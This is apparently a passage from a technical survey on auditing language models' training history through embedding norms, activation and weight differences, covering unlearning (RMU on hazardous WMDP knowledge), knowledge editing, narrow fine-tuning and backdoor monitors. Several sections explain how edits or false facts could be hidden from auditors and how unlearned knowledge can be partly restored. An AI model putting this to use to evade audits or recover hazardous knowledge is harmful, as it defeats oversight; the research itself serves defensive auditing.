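*TIDE* (2026) estimates that a token that appears once in every 120 million tokens receives at most a hundred-thousandth as much gradient signal as one that appears once in every 120. But AdamW removes much of the difference in gradient size, so the embedding norms may differ by a much smaller factor. Before using large norms as evidence, an auditor would have to find out how norm and frequency are related in the model being audited.

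### What the embeddings of gpt-oss suggest

OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 with only a general description of their training data. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, used the models' embedding norms to look for more detail. About 936 of the roughly 200,000 tokens had norms close to 2, far below the rest. These were mostly reserved tokens, along with bytes that do not occur in valid text, so one would expect them never to appear in training.

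Finke attributed the low norms to weight decay. A reader objected that this explanation assumes untied embeddings, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) supports that assumption. A single matrix for 201,088 tokens and 2,880 channels would have 579 million parameters, but the card lists 1.16 billion for the embeddings and output rows together, which is enough for two such matrices.

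The card does not specify whether weight decay applied to the embeddings. A norm of 2 corresponds to a typical entry of 0.04, which could be the random starting value. The tokens look unseen either way, but the difference matters for another of Finke's ideas, estimating the number of training steps from the average norm of this group. That estimate is impossible without the starting norm, the learning rate and the amount of decay.

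The English tokens with the largest norms, all above 210, include " code", " accordingly" and " logic". Finke suggested that the last stage of training may have been reinforcement learning on code, or that tokens used in reasoning receive especially large updates. OpenAI describes reinforcement learning on coding, maths and science problems. But reinforcement learning can update a token's embedding whether the response containing it scores well or badly, and the norm does not reflect the direction of an update. The norms are therefore consistent with training on code and reasoning, but they do not show which behaviour was rewarded.

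Many of the Chinese tokens with the largest norms are phrases from gambling and adult websites. Finke asked five OpenAI models, including GPT-5, to translate 50 of these tokens and name their language, four times each, to test whether the models had learned them. The models recognized some tokens consistently and others not at all. Claude 4, which Finke used as a control, always answered correctly, so the phrases can be translated.

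Finke concluded that the recognized phrases had been in the training data and that the others probably had not. The first conclusion is well supported, but the embedding norms are evidence against the second. In an untied model, the input embedding of a token that never appeared in training should have a norm near 2, like those of other unseen tokens. The embeddings of the unrecognized phrases have norms of about 200, so these tokens probably did appear, but too rarely or in too little context for the models to learn what they meant.

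The source of the phrases is less certain. The more GitHub search results a phrase had, the more often models recognized it, with a correlation of 0.448. Finke treats this as only weak evidence that the training data included GitHub, because the same phrases may also be common elsewhere. Some of the GitHub pages are blocklists for content filters, so a model could have learned an adult website's name without training on any of the site's pages.

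### Comparing embeddings before and after later training

Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models inherit near-zero embeddings from their base models. If a token's embedding is near zero in the base model but has a normal size in the fine-tuned model, the later training very probably included that token. This could reveal undisclosed training on a new language or chat format.

In gated models such as Mamba, which replace some or all attention with a running summary of earlier text, an embedding that stays near zero is weaker evidence that its token was missing from the training data. A near-zero token in these models can produce a gradient more than 10³⁰ times the normal size. Common training software squares every gradient to calculate their total size, and the square of such a large gradient overflows to infinity. The software then divides every gradient by infinity, which sets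 them all to zero for that step, so the token's embedding does not recover. This happened on about 20% of steps when Liu and colleagues trained Nemotron-3-Nano-4B on Telugu text. The affected tokens were in the training data, but their embeddings stayed near zero.

Some fine-tuning methods do not change the embeddings. LoRA, for example, trains a small set of added weights and usually leaves the embeddings frozen, so their norms stay the same whatever the new training data contains.

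## Unlearning and knowledge editing

Unlearning tries to remove a trained model's knowledge of a topic, while knowledge editing changes individual facts. Some methods of both kinds change the size of activations as part of how they work, so they are the most likely place to find a link between an unusually large value and a specific event in a model's history. One prominent unlearning method trains the model to produce activation vectors of a chosen length when it reads about the topic, and common editing methods enlarge the matrices they edit. An auditor can see the longer vectors only if she tries text on the right topic. Enlarged matrices affect ordinary text too, but an editor can avoid enlarging them.

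### How RMU sets a vector's length

*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), along with multiple-choice questions that test hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RMU fine-tunes a model on two sets of text. The forget set covers the topic to remove, and the retain set is ordinary Wikipedia text. Let h(x) be the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer when the model reads text x, and h₀(x) the same vector in the original model. The loss is

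L = E‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α E‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where x_f comes from the forget set, x_r comes from the retain set, and E is an average over texts. The vector u has length 1 and a random direction, which stays fixed during training. The coefficient c sets the target's length, and α sets how strongly the second term holds other activations in place.

The first term is zero only when h(x_f) equals c·u, which has length c. Suppose a model has two channels, u is (0.6, 0.8), and a token in the forget set has the vector (1.2, −0.5), whose length is 1.3. If c is 6.5, the target c·u is (3.9, 5.2), and reaching it makes the vector five times as long. If c is 300, the target is (180, 240), and the vector becomes about 230 times as long.

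| Model | Target layer | c | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |

An earlier version of RMU pushed activations in a direction meant to represent a novice's knowledge, found by comparing prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" with their expert equivalents. Further tests showed that it worked by making the activations longer, not because of the direction, so the researchers switched to a random one. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) reports that RMU cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7% to 28.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad general-knowledge test, fell only from 58.1% to 56.8%.

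### Longer vectors without extreme activations

A vector can be much longer without containing a massive activation. RMU draws each entry of u uniformly between 0 and 1 and then scales u to length 1, which spreads the target across all the channels. In Mixtral-8x7B, which has 4,096 channels, a target of length 300 has a root-mean-square size of 300 / √4,096, or about 4.7, and its largest entry is about 8. For Zephyr-7B, the largest entry is about 0.2. Both are far below the threshold of 100, so measuring the maximum activation M would probably not detect either target.

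An auditor looking for signs of RMU should measure the length of the vectors at later tokens rather than at the first token, where massive activations usually occur. The first token's vector does not depend on the text that follows. If every text starts with the same special token, RMU's two terms therefore pull the same vector towards different targets, and α gives much more weight to keeping the original vector.

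RMU's effect on activations is clear when the model reads text on the unlearned topic. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that in Yi-34B, activations on the forget set became much longer after about 200 training steps, while those on harmless text from the same subjects stayed close to their original length. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal study from 2024, compared Zephyr-7B before and after RMU on a handful of hazardous prompts. The length of the last token's vector jumped at exactly the layer that RMU had targeted, so in this case an auditor who knew the topic could have identified the layer.

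She would first have to guess the unlearned topic, and harmless biology text might not be close enough to it. If she did find the right prompts, she might not need the activations, because RMU models often answer such prompts with gibberish.

The length also depends on the target layer. Dang and colleagues applied RMU to different layers of Zephyr-7B with c fixed at 6.5. In layers 3 to 10, activation vectors on the forget set started shorter than 6.5 and grew towards it. In layers 11 to 31, they started longer and stayed the same length. The loss should have shortened them, but it failed to converge, and the unlearning was less effective.

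Dang and colleagues therefore replaced c with β‖h₀(x_f)‖, a multiple of the vector's original length, and set β to 5. A vector of length 20 then has a target length of 100, whereas ordinary RMU would have left it at about 20. This variant works in most layers, but the resulting length varies with the original length, so it is harder to recognize without the original model. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes modifying RMU to perturb some features more than others, which could leave a different pattern.

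### Detecting unlearning with unrelated prompts

An auditor who cannot guess which topic was unlearned needs a trace that appears on text about other topics. Yiwei Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, looked for one in four open models: Zephyr-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B. They gave the original and unlearned versions of each model the same prompts, then trained a small classifier to tell which version had produced each response, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

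The researchers tested RMU and negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes a model less likely to produce the forget text. If the original model gives a text probability p₀ and the current model gives it p, NPO's loss is

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where β is a positive constant that is unrelated to the one in Dang's method. The loss falls as p falls and has no term for the size of any activation.

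The table shows how often the classifier recognized RMU from the text of the responses alone. Only the hazardous questions relate to what the models had unlearned.

| Model | Classifier's training prompts | Hazardous questions | MMLU questions | Chat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Hazardous and MMLU | 93% | 79% | 68% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Hazardous only | 95% | 52% | 55% |
| Yi-34B | Hazardous and MMLU | 94% | 96% | 87% |

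Yiwei Chen and colleagues report that, on the unrelated MMLU questions, the classifier's accuracy from text alone was 77% for Qwen2.5-14B and only 54% for Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on unrelated prompts generally exceeded 90% when the classifier used the vector from which the model computes its token scores. NPO was easier to detect. In Zephyr-7B, text alone gave 99% to 100% accuracy in every setting, because NPO had damaged the model's responses more generally.

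Even 54% accuracy could be useful if the auditor can collect many responses. If the classifier were right 54% of the time on each version and its errors were independent, a majority vote over 1,000 responses would identify the version more than 99% of the time. The errors are probably not independent, since a classifier may misclassify one model's style in the same way every time.

Yiwei Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models, but *The WMDP Benchmark* used a c of 300 for Yi-34B and only 6.5 for Zephyr-7B. If the detection experiments used similar settings, the larger c may partly explain the easier detection. The experiments also covered only four models, none larger than 34 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the trend continues in much larger ones.

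To locate the trace, Yiwei Chen and colleagues projected the activations on unrelated prompts onto the direction in which they varied most. After NPO, the distribution shifted in the final layer. After RMU, it shifted not in the final layer but in the feed-forward blocks that RMU had modified, including layers 13, 14 and 15 of Yi-34B. Layer 15 is the target layer in the table of RMU settings, and the other two come just before it. An auditor with both versions of the model could therefore have found the edited layers from unrelated prompts, using the shift in the overall distribution of activations rather than their extreme values.

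Without the original model, she would have to use a classifier trained on other models. Of the four classifiers tested on LLaMA-3.1-8B, one, presumably the one trained on that model, was right 99.6% of the time, and the other three 75% to 82%. An error rate of 18% to 25% would produce many false alarms if few of the models she examined had undergone unlearning, though Yiwei Chen and colleagues describe this transfer as strong generalization. The classifiers also learned only to separate original models from unlearned ones. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can shift activations on unrelated text too, so a positive result might not mean unlearning.

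Other methods may leave fewer traces in the activations. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes models whose performance collapses while their internal features stay largely intact. Small weight changes near the output layer can cause this, and an auditor who measured only the middle layers could miss these changes.

### Identifying what a model has unlearned

An auditor can know that a model has undergone unlearning without knowing which topic it unlearned. To identify the topic, the auditor can collect candidate texts and test whether the model responds unusually to some of them. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) did this with 258 models and four unlearning methods, and identified examples from the forget set with up to 99% accuracy. Yiwei Chen and colleagues used the uncertainty of a model's predictions and related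 statistics, and reached more than 70%.

Access to the original model helps here too. In experiments with GPTNeo-1.3B, a small open model, *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that comparing the model before and after unlearning identified the removed data better than standard tests on the original model alone. All these tests depend on the auditor's list of candidates, so they cannot identify a forgotten topic that the list omits.

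### How repeated edits enlarge a matrix

Knowledge editing leaves a trace that does not depend on guessing a topic. The most studied methods change facts such as "The capital of Malaysia is Kuala Lumpur" by altering the last matrix of one or more feed-forward blocks. Call this matrix W, and let k be the vector that enters it at the last token of "Malaysia". The matrix's current output is v_old = Wk. The editor uses gradient descent to find an output v_new that would make the model name Singapore instead, then changes W to produce it. In the simplest version, the update is

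W_new = W + (v_new − v_old)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

Multiplying W_new by k gives v_new, as intended. Expanding the squared norm of W_new, which is the sum of its squared entries, gives

‖W_new‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

The matrix's norm therefore grows whenever the new output is longer than the old one. If k has length 2 and the edit lengthens the output from 3 to 5, the squared norm rises by (25 − 9) / 4 = 4.

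A weight matrix with a larger norm produces longer output vectors, so if each edit lengthens the output it targets by a similar proportion, the growth compounds. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) derives exponential growth in the squared norm and reports the same growth in experiments.

In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to each of three open models, in batches of 100. In Llama3-8B, two of the methods they tested, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, changed layers 4 to 8. The researchers measured the norm of each block's output as a share of the total across all blocks, averaged over 30,000 passages of Wikipedia text.

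| Llama3-8B | Norm of edited matrices | Layer 8's share of total output |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 1 | 1% |
| After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits | about 2 times as large | 7% |
| After 10,000 MEMIT edits | more than 10 times as large | almost 40% |

After the MEMIT edits, the five edited layers produced 85% of the total. The matrices in other layers kept their original norms. An auditor could therefore have found the edited layers by comparing neighbouring layers, without knowing the edited facts and perhaps without the original model. But the measurements cover whole vectors, so they don't show whether editing created massive activations or, if so, in which channels.

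*Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found the same pattern in GPT2-XL with four editing methods. The norm of the edited matrix always grew, while the norms of the other matrices stayed constant. These experiments used old or fairly small open models, so it is unclear how large the effect would be in a current frontier model.

The trace is also smaller when there are fewer edits. If the norm grows exponentially and reaches ten times its original size after 10,000 edits, it will be 26% larger after 1,000 edits, 2.3% larger after 100 and 0.02% larger after one. Planting a single false fact would therefore hardly change the norm.

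### Recovering the edited fact

The norm identifies the edited layer but not the edited fact. Edited facts can be recognizable by the probability the model assigns them, which is often too high. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama3-8B assigned an average probability of 49% to facts from its pretraining and 99% to facts added by the editing method EMMET. When they stopped the gradient descent as soon as the new fact became the most likely answer, the average for edited facts fell to 61%.

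*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) trained classifiers to recognize edited facts from internal activations and output probabilities. The classifiers worked reliably on two models and four editing methods. However, the auditor has to supply the fact to check, and the study left open whether a classifier could tell if a model had been edited at all.

If she has the original model, she can subtract its weights from the new ones. Each edit in the simple formula adds a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector, so twenty unrelated edits give a difference of rank 20. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) uses the rank to count the edits, then scores a list of candidate subjects by how well their activations match the difference. The count cannot exceed 4,096 for a matrix that writes to 4,096 channels, because that is the highest rank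 the matrix can have, and rounding the weights could make the count less accurate.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to infer the new object ("Singapore" in the example) with high accuracy from the edited weights alone, without the original model or a list of subjects. It also shows how to distinguish edited weights from unedited ones. These methods give better evidence about a specific change than an enlarged norm does, and they don't depend on finding an extreme activation.

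### Editing without norm growth

The norm trace is strongest when editing goes badly, and an auditor would then notice the damage without measuring activations. After 10,000 MEMIT edits, for example, Llama3-8B gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in only about half of the cases and had lost much of its general ability.

Gupta and colleagues reduced the damage by adding λ‖W_new − W‖² to the editing loss, which penalizes large changes, and by stopping the gradient descent early. The success rate rose from 50% to 89%, and the model kept its general abilities. The layers' shares of the total output stayed very close to those in the unedited model, so the better method also removed most of the trace of editing.

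Other methods also limit norm growth. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) protects the most important directions in the original matrix, which greatly reduced norm growth in GPT-J over 10,000 edits. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) multiplies the original matrix by an orthogonal one. This rotates or reflects the original matrix's columns without changing their lengths, so the norm stays the same after any number of edits.

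Penalizing the size of an edit can keep a model's weight norm in the normal range, so a normal norm is weak evidence that nobody has edited the model. But the penalty does not raise the rank of the change, so an auditor with the original weights could still look for a low-rank difference after a modest number of edits.

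## Fine-tuning on a narrow subject

An auditor who has a model's original weights can find a modest number of edited facts, because each edit adds a simple matrix. Fine-tuning can change nearly every weight, so its subject is harder to isolate. But when all the training text is about one subject, researchers have identified it by subtracting a reference model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. They have learned much less from the largest activations alone.

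### One outlier dimension can perform a task

Rudman and colleagues ran an early test of whether fine-tuning leaves information in unusual channels. They fine-tuned eight small models, including BERT, GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, on five tasks with two possible answers each, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They repeated every task with four seeds, for 20 runs per model.

In GPT-2, the three channels with the highest variance before fine-tuning remained the top three afterwards, and some channels were outliers in all 20 runs. Only 8 different channels were ever outliers in GPT-2, compared with 62 in BERT, though a small group of BERT's outliers recurred across tasks and seeds. Pythia's outliers were less consistent, and in its two smaller models no channel was an outlier in more than 70% of runs.

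Every run in this experiment started from the same pretrained weights, and the seeds affected only fine-tuning. The result therefore doesn't conflict with McClendon and colleagues' finding that different pretraining seeds produce different large channels. BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller model distilled from BERT, even shared their four most common outliers. Outlier locations thus seem to reflect a model's origins much more than its latest task.

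Rudman and colleagues then tested how well the highest-variance channel could perform each task by itself. They chose one answer when the channel's value was above a threshold and the other when it was below.

| Model | Film reviews, whole model | Film reviews, one channel | Five-task average, whole model | Five-task average, one channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 91.7% | 81.9% | 79.7% |
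| BERT | 91.9% | 77.6% | 83.6% | 69.4% |
| Pythia-70M | 87.3% | 72.6% | 76.2% | 65.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 89.3% | 86.6% | 80.1% | 74.7% |
| Pythia-410M | 94.5% | 92.2% | 84.7% | 75.0% |

Averaged across tasks, one of GPT-2's 768 channels was almost as accurate as the whole model. Results differed widely between some tasks. In Pythia-410M, a single channel matched the whole model's 91.4% accuracy at judging whether a sentence answers a question. But it scored only 47.7% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 71.9% for the whole model.

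These results depend on knowing the task. To set the threshold, Rudman and colleagues tried 201 values around the channel's mean, in both directions, and kept the rule that gave the most correct answers on labelled training examples. An auditor who doesn't know the task has no correct answers with which to choose a rule this way.

Suppose one copy of GPT-2 has learned to sort reviews by sentiment and another to recognize paraphrases, and both use the same channel. A high value means "positive" in the first copy and "paraphrase" in the second. In both copies, the auditor would see the same channel, which was already an outlier before fine-tuning.

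She could read the texts that produce the highest and lowest values and guess how they differ. But her texts would have to include examples of whatever the task distinguishes, and outlier dimensions also vary for other reasons, such as token frequency. She might also choose the wrong channel. On the question-answering task, BERT's highest-variance channel scored 69.7%, while the channel with the fifth-highest variance came within 0.6% of the whole model's accuracy.

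### Subtracting the reference model

A reference model makes it possible to remove what was there before fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a fine-tuned model and its reference model on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtracted one residual-stream vector from the other for each of the first five tokens, and averaged over the samples:

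δ_j = average of (h_tuned,j − h_ref,j)

Here j is the token's position. Averaging over texts removes differences that depend on the text and keeps any shift present in every text. For example, suppose fine-tuning raises one channel by 0.1 in every text, but the difference in that channel also varies between texts with a standard deviation of 1. The shift would not be visible in a single text, but it is easy to see in the average over 10,000 texts, which has a standard deviation of 0.01, a tenth of the shift.

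Minder and colleagues decoded each average difference into words in two ways. The simpler one applies the model's last step, which converts a vector into a score for every token. The other, called Patchscope, gave better results. It uses a prompt that pairs a few arbitrary words with themselves, such as "man" with "man", and ends in a question mark. They replace the vector at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ_j. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to predict words that the inserted vector represents.

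They also steered the model by adding a scaled copy of the difference, δ_j, at every token while the model wrote. A second language model judged the results, and they used the largest scale at which the text remained coherent.

The table gives three examples. The last model was fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers, a known way to pass on a preference without mentioning it.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Some of the decoded words |
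|---|---|---|
| False claims about baking cakes | Gemma 3 1B | "Culinary", "masterful" |
| Risky financial advice | Qwen2.5 7B | "stocks", "investments" |
| Numbers that induce a love of cats | Qwen2.5 7B | "cat", "tiger", "kitty" |

When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat model offered a "cozy cat coffee". The difference therefore reflected something the model had learned that the training text never stated. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 decoded words were relevant to the fine-tuning across all the models.

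Massive activations mostly interfere with this method. Before inserting a difference, Minder and colleagues rescale it to the average length of the fine-tuned model's vectors. They exclude the first three tokens from that average because attention sinks often make those tokens' vectors abnormally long. Subtraction cancels a massive activation only if fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. A 0.5% change in an activation of 13,000 would leave a difference of 65 in one channel, which could hide a small shift spread over the others. This is a reason to examine several positions. Minder and colleagues found that the most informative position varied between models, and that tokens more than 100 positions into the text still carried some information about the subject.

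### How often an agent identified the subject

Minder and colleagues measured how useful the differences were by giving them to an auditing agent based on GPT-5. The agent received the decoded words, along with steered and ordinary responses to 20 prompts. It could then send a limited number of further prompts to both models before describing what the fine-tuning had been for. A control agent received the ordinary responses and could send prompts, but had no access to the models' internals.

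The 33 test models came from seven base models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban. Six had trained on bad advice that made them misbehave more generally, six played a game in which they gave hints about a secret word, and the last was the cat model.

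Another language model, which was given the right answer, graded each description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant that the agent had found the broad subject, and a 4 or 5 required specific details.

| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
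| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with activation differences did much better even when it could not send any prompts of its own. Switching the agent model to Gemini 2.5 Pro or using other graders made no clear difference. The control agents did well only on the word-game models, which revealed the game when prompted.

The agent usually found the subject but not the details. For the cake model, an auditor would probably find out that the fine-tuning was about baking, but not which false claims the model had learned. The agent also knew from the start that the model had been fine-tuned, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would invent a subject for a model that had none.

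An auditor may have only a public base model to compare with a suspicious model that has gone through both chat training and further fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues tested this case with five false facts in each of two models, Qwen3 1.7B and a Llama 3.2 model. They compared each fine-tuned chat model with the original base model instead of the chat model it came from. The trace became weaker, but the agent's grades did not change significantly.

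Ordinary instruction tuning can change the maximum activation by more than a quarter, which would hide a small later change in M. The decoded difference still revealed the later subject, which is encouraging. Oddly, though, training on a few false facts stood out more clearly than all of the chat training. Minder and colleagues consider this a sign that the traces in their test models are artificially strong.

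### Why the trace forms

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by making baking words more likely everywhere, including at the first few tokens, before the subject is clear. Without documents on other subjects, training doesn't penalize this.

They tested the explanation by undoing the shift. Let u be a vector of length 1 in the direction of δ_j. At every token, they replaced the fine-tuned model's value along u with the reference model's:

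h_new = h_tuned − (u · h_tuned)u + (u · h_ref)u

Removing the activation shift caused by fine-tuning changes the vector along only one direction. If the shift reflects overfitting, removing it should worsen predictions on the fine-tuning documents and improve them on unrelated text.

The loss on the fine-tuning documents clearly rose in all three models. On unrelated text, it fell in the Qwen and Llama models, as predicted, but rose slightly in Gemma 3 1B. Replacing values along unrelated directions had about the same effect on Gemma, so this rise may have come from the replacement itself. Minder and colleagues think fine-tuning had changed Gemma's internal vectors so much that inserting any of the old values disrupted them.

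The evidence for overfitting is therefore good in two models and incomplete in the third. It is also consistent with catastrophic forgetting, an older observation that new training overwrites what a network learned before. But the evidence covers only models trained on false facts. The cat model's training text contained nothing about cats, so a simple bias toward words in the training data cannot explain its trace.

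### The objection from mixed training data

If overfitting causes the trace, adding unrelated text to the training data should remove it. Suppose a constant preference for baking words lowers the loss by 0.02 on each cake document and raises it by 0.2 on each ordinary web page. One web page for every ten cake documents would then cancel the benefit. The model would achieve a lower loss by preferring baking words only when the text is about baking.

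Minder and colleagues added up to 80,000 ordinary web pages to a fine-tuning set of 40,000 false-fact documents. Adding as few as 4,000 pages substantially weakened the trace. With equal numbers of documents and web pages, no agent achieved an average grade above 2 in any setting. With twice as many web pages as documents, steered text was hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered text.

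Adding web pages also made the models learn the false facts less well, though how much less depended on the model. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first 4,000 pages removed the trace but also some of the false belief. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B lost much less of the belief, and some relevant words remained in Qwen even at the highest ratio. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the belief.

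This is a serious problem for auditors, because someone who wanted to hide a false fact could add ordinary text to the training data, though training would take longer and the effect might be weaker. Many developers already mix their data for other reasons. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training, and weaker but partly detectable traces in vision-language models adapted to a particular field.

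It is also a problem for research. Safety researchers often study hidden behaviour in models they have fine-tuned on a single subject, because they then know what they should find. If such models have an unusually obvious trace, a method that works on them may fail on a model trained on many subjects at once. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the fine-tuning data while checking that the model still learns the intended behaviour.

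The objection is weaker for small, careless fine-tuning runs. An open model can have thousands of published fine-tuned versions, and some of their creators will have trained on one subject without mixing in other data. The method is useful for auditing these models, as long as the auditor doesn't treat a missing trace as evidence that the model had no narrow fine-tuning.

Mixing may not remove all the information. It did weaken the shift, since undoing the shift had a smaller effect on the mixed models' loss. But the method detects only shifts that appear on unrelated text. A model whose activations shift only on text that mentions cakes could still have changed a great deal, and an auditor would need another method to find the change.

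### The largest directions of weight change

The weights contain changes whether or not a particular text activates them. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the reference model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and look for the directions of greatest change. For a weight matrix, call the difference ΔW. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, writes it as a sum of simple matrices in order of size:

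ΔW = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Fine-tuning then changes the output for an input vector a by ΔW a = Σ σ_i (v_i · a) u_i. Suppose σ₁ is 5 and the other σ_i are close to zero. Fine-tuning has added a vector of length 10 in direction u₁ if v₁ · a is 2, and almost nothing if v₁ · a is 0. So if a token has an unusually strong component along u₁, fine-tuning probably affected it.

Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 directions from each of two matrices in every layer, which gives 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. They run ordinary text through the fine-tuned model and record the range of cosine similarities between its activations and each direction. They treat any later input as suspicious if its cosine similarity with any direction falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

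The false-alarm rate depends on how much ordinary text the monitor has processed. If a new input comes from the same source as n − 1 earlier ones, it has at most a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum in any one direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after about 256,000 inputs, although the actual rate can fall that low sooner.

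In three of their tests, the researchers used models that had unlearned a subject. They set the normal ranges using chats with that subject removed, then asked each model about it.

| Model | Unlearned subject | Responses flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHP | Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.8% |
| Zephyr-7B with RMU | Hazardous knowledge, tested on biology | 36.2% | 0.7% |
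| Circuit Breaker | Harmful requests | 95.4% | 0.9% |

On 13 models with backdoors, the method flagged 44% to 100% of responses to prompts containing the trigger, with false-alarm rates of at most 1.2%.

In Zephyr-7B, the directions also helped to reverse the unlearning. When the researchers removed the model's activations along the directions that triggered an alarm, its accuracy on the biology questions rose from 31.2% to 56.2%, compared with 63.7% before unlearning. This required making the alarm more sensitive, which raised false alarms to 8.5%. Even so, the result is good evidence that part of what the later training changed lies along these directions.

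A monitor can flag a question about Harry Potter without being given the subject the model has unlearned, but the person who chose the question already knew it. An auditor who doesn't know the subject can instead run a large and varied collection of text through the model and read the passages that produce the most extreme activations. When Zhong and Raghunathan did this with the WHP model, many of the prompts at the extremes were about Harry Potter, although they had not set the method to search for that subject.

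They then did the same with instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using a million chat transcripts. The table shows how often certain keywords appeared in the most extreme transcripts and in OLMo's public fine-tuning data. Midjourney is an image generator.

| Keyword | OLMo extremes | Qwen extremes | Llama extremes | OLMo fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Midjourney" | 1.6% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
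| "Marketing" | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| "Equation" | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| "Math" | 1.2% | 1.7% | 1.8% | 3.4% |

The transcripts about Midjourney led Zhong and Raghunathan to a set of shared chatbot conversations in OLMo's fine-tuning data. This is a success, because they found a specific and fairly small part of the data without knowing to look for it. All three models processed the same transcripts, so their contents alone can't explain why the keyword was three times as common in OLMo's extremes as in Llama's.

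How often a keyword appears among the extremes does not reliably indicate how much training data contained it. "Midjourney" and "Marketing" were equally common in OLMo's extremes, but the fine-tuning data had 27 times as many examples of "Marketing". The researchers also chose keywords after grouping the transcripts by subject, and the grouping was noisy. The fine-tuning data for Qwen and Llama is private, so the researchers' conclusions about Chinese political text and equation solving in those models are plausible but unconfirmed.

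Subtracting activations can reveal a subject from unrelated text, but only if fine-tuning shifts the activations on every input. Subtracting weights can find a change that appears only on certain inputs, but the auditor needs text that includes such inputs to interpret it. Neither method looks for the largest activations. Both compare models channel by channel, so renumbering the fine-tuned model's channels would defeat them until the auditor matched the channels up again. Zhong and Raghunathan point out that the unusually large difference in weights would at least reveal that someone had altered the model this way.

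The weight method is unreliable without a reference model. When it was applied directly to the fine-tuned weights, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

### Super weights

A few individual weights, called super weights, strongly influence a model's extreme activations. In some models, removing a handful of them ruins the model's predictions. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting two of them to zero in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13 to 47,951. If fine-tuning acted mainly through such weights, an auditor would have very few weights to check.

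Their results suggest that it doesn't. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B on school science questions with four possible answers, changing only selected weights.

| Weights trained | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.7% |
| Super weights | 100 | 25.3% |
| Super weights | 4,096 | 26.3% |
| Super weights and their neighbours | About 36,900 | 25.6% |
| Random weights in the same type of matrix | 4,096 | 64.2% |
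| Low-rank update to the same type of matrix | 1.3 million | 68.8% |

Training only the super weights lowered the model's performance to chance, while training the same number of random weights improved it. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that a weight can be essential without being a good choice to train alone. The comparison with random weights used only one seed. The larger sets of weights also include those with the largest magnitudes, and magnitude is a poor guide to importance, since removing the two largest weights in five other models had almost no effect.

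The researchers also measured the super weights before and after ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, and their average size changed by only 0.03%. This does not show that later training has little effect on them, because the LoRA updates applied only to attention matrices, and most of the largest weights are in feed-forward blocks, where they could not have changed. A better test would measure them after the low-rank update to the feed-forward matrices, which did improve the model.

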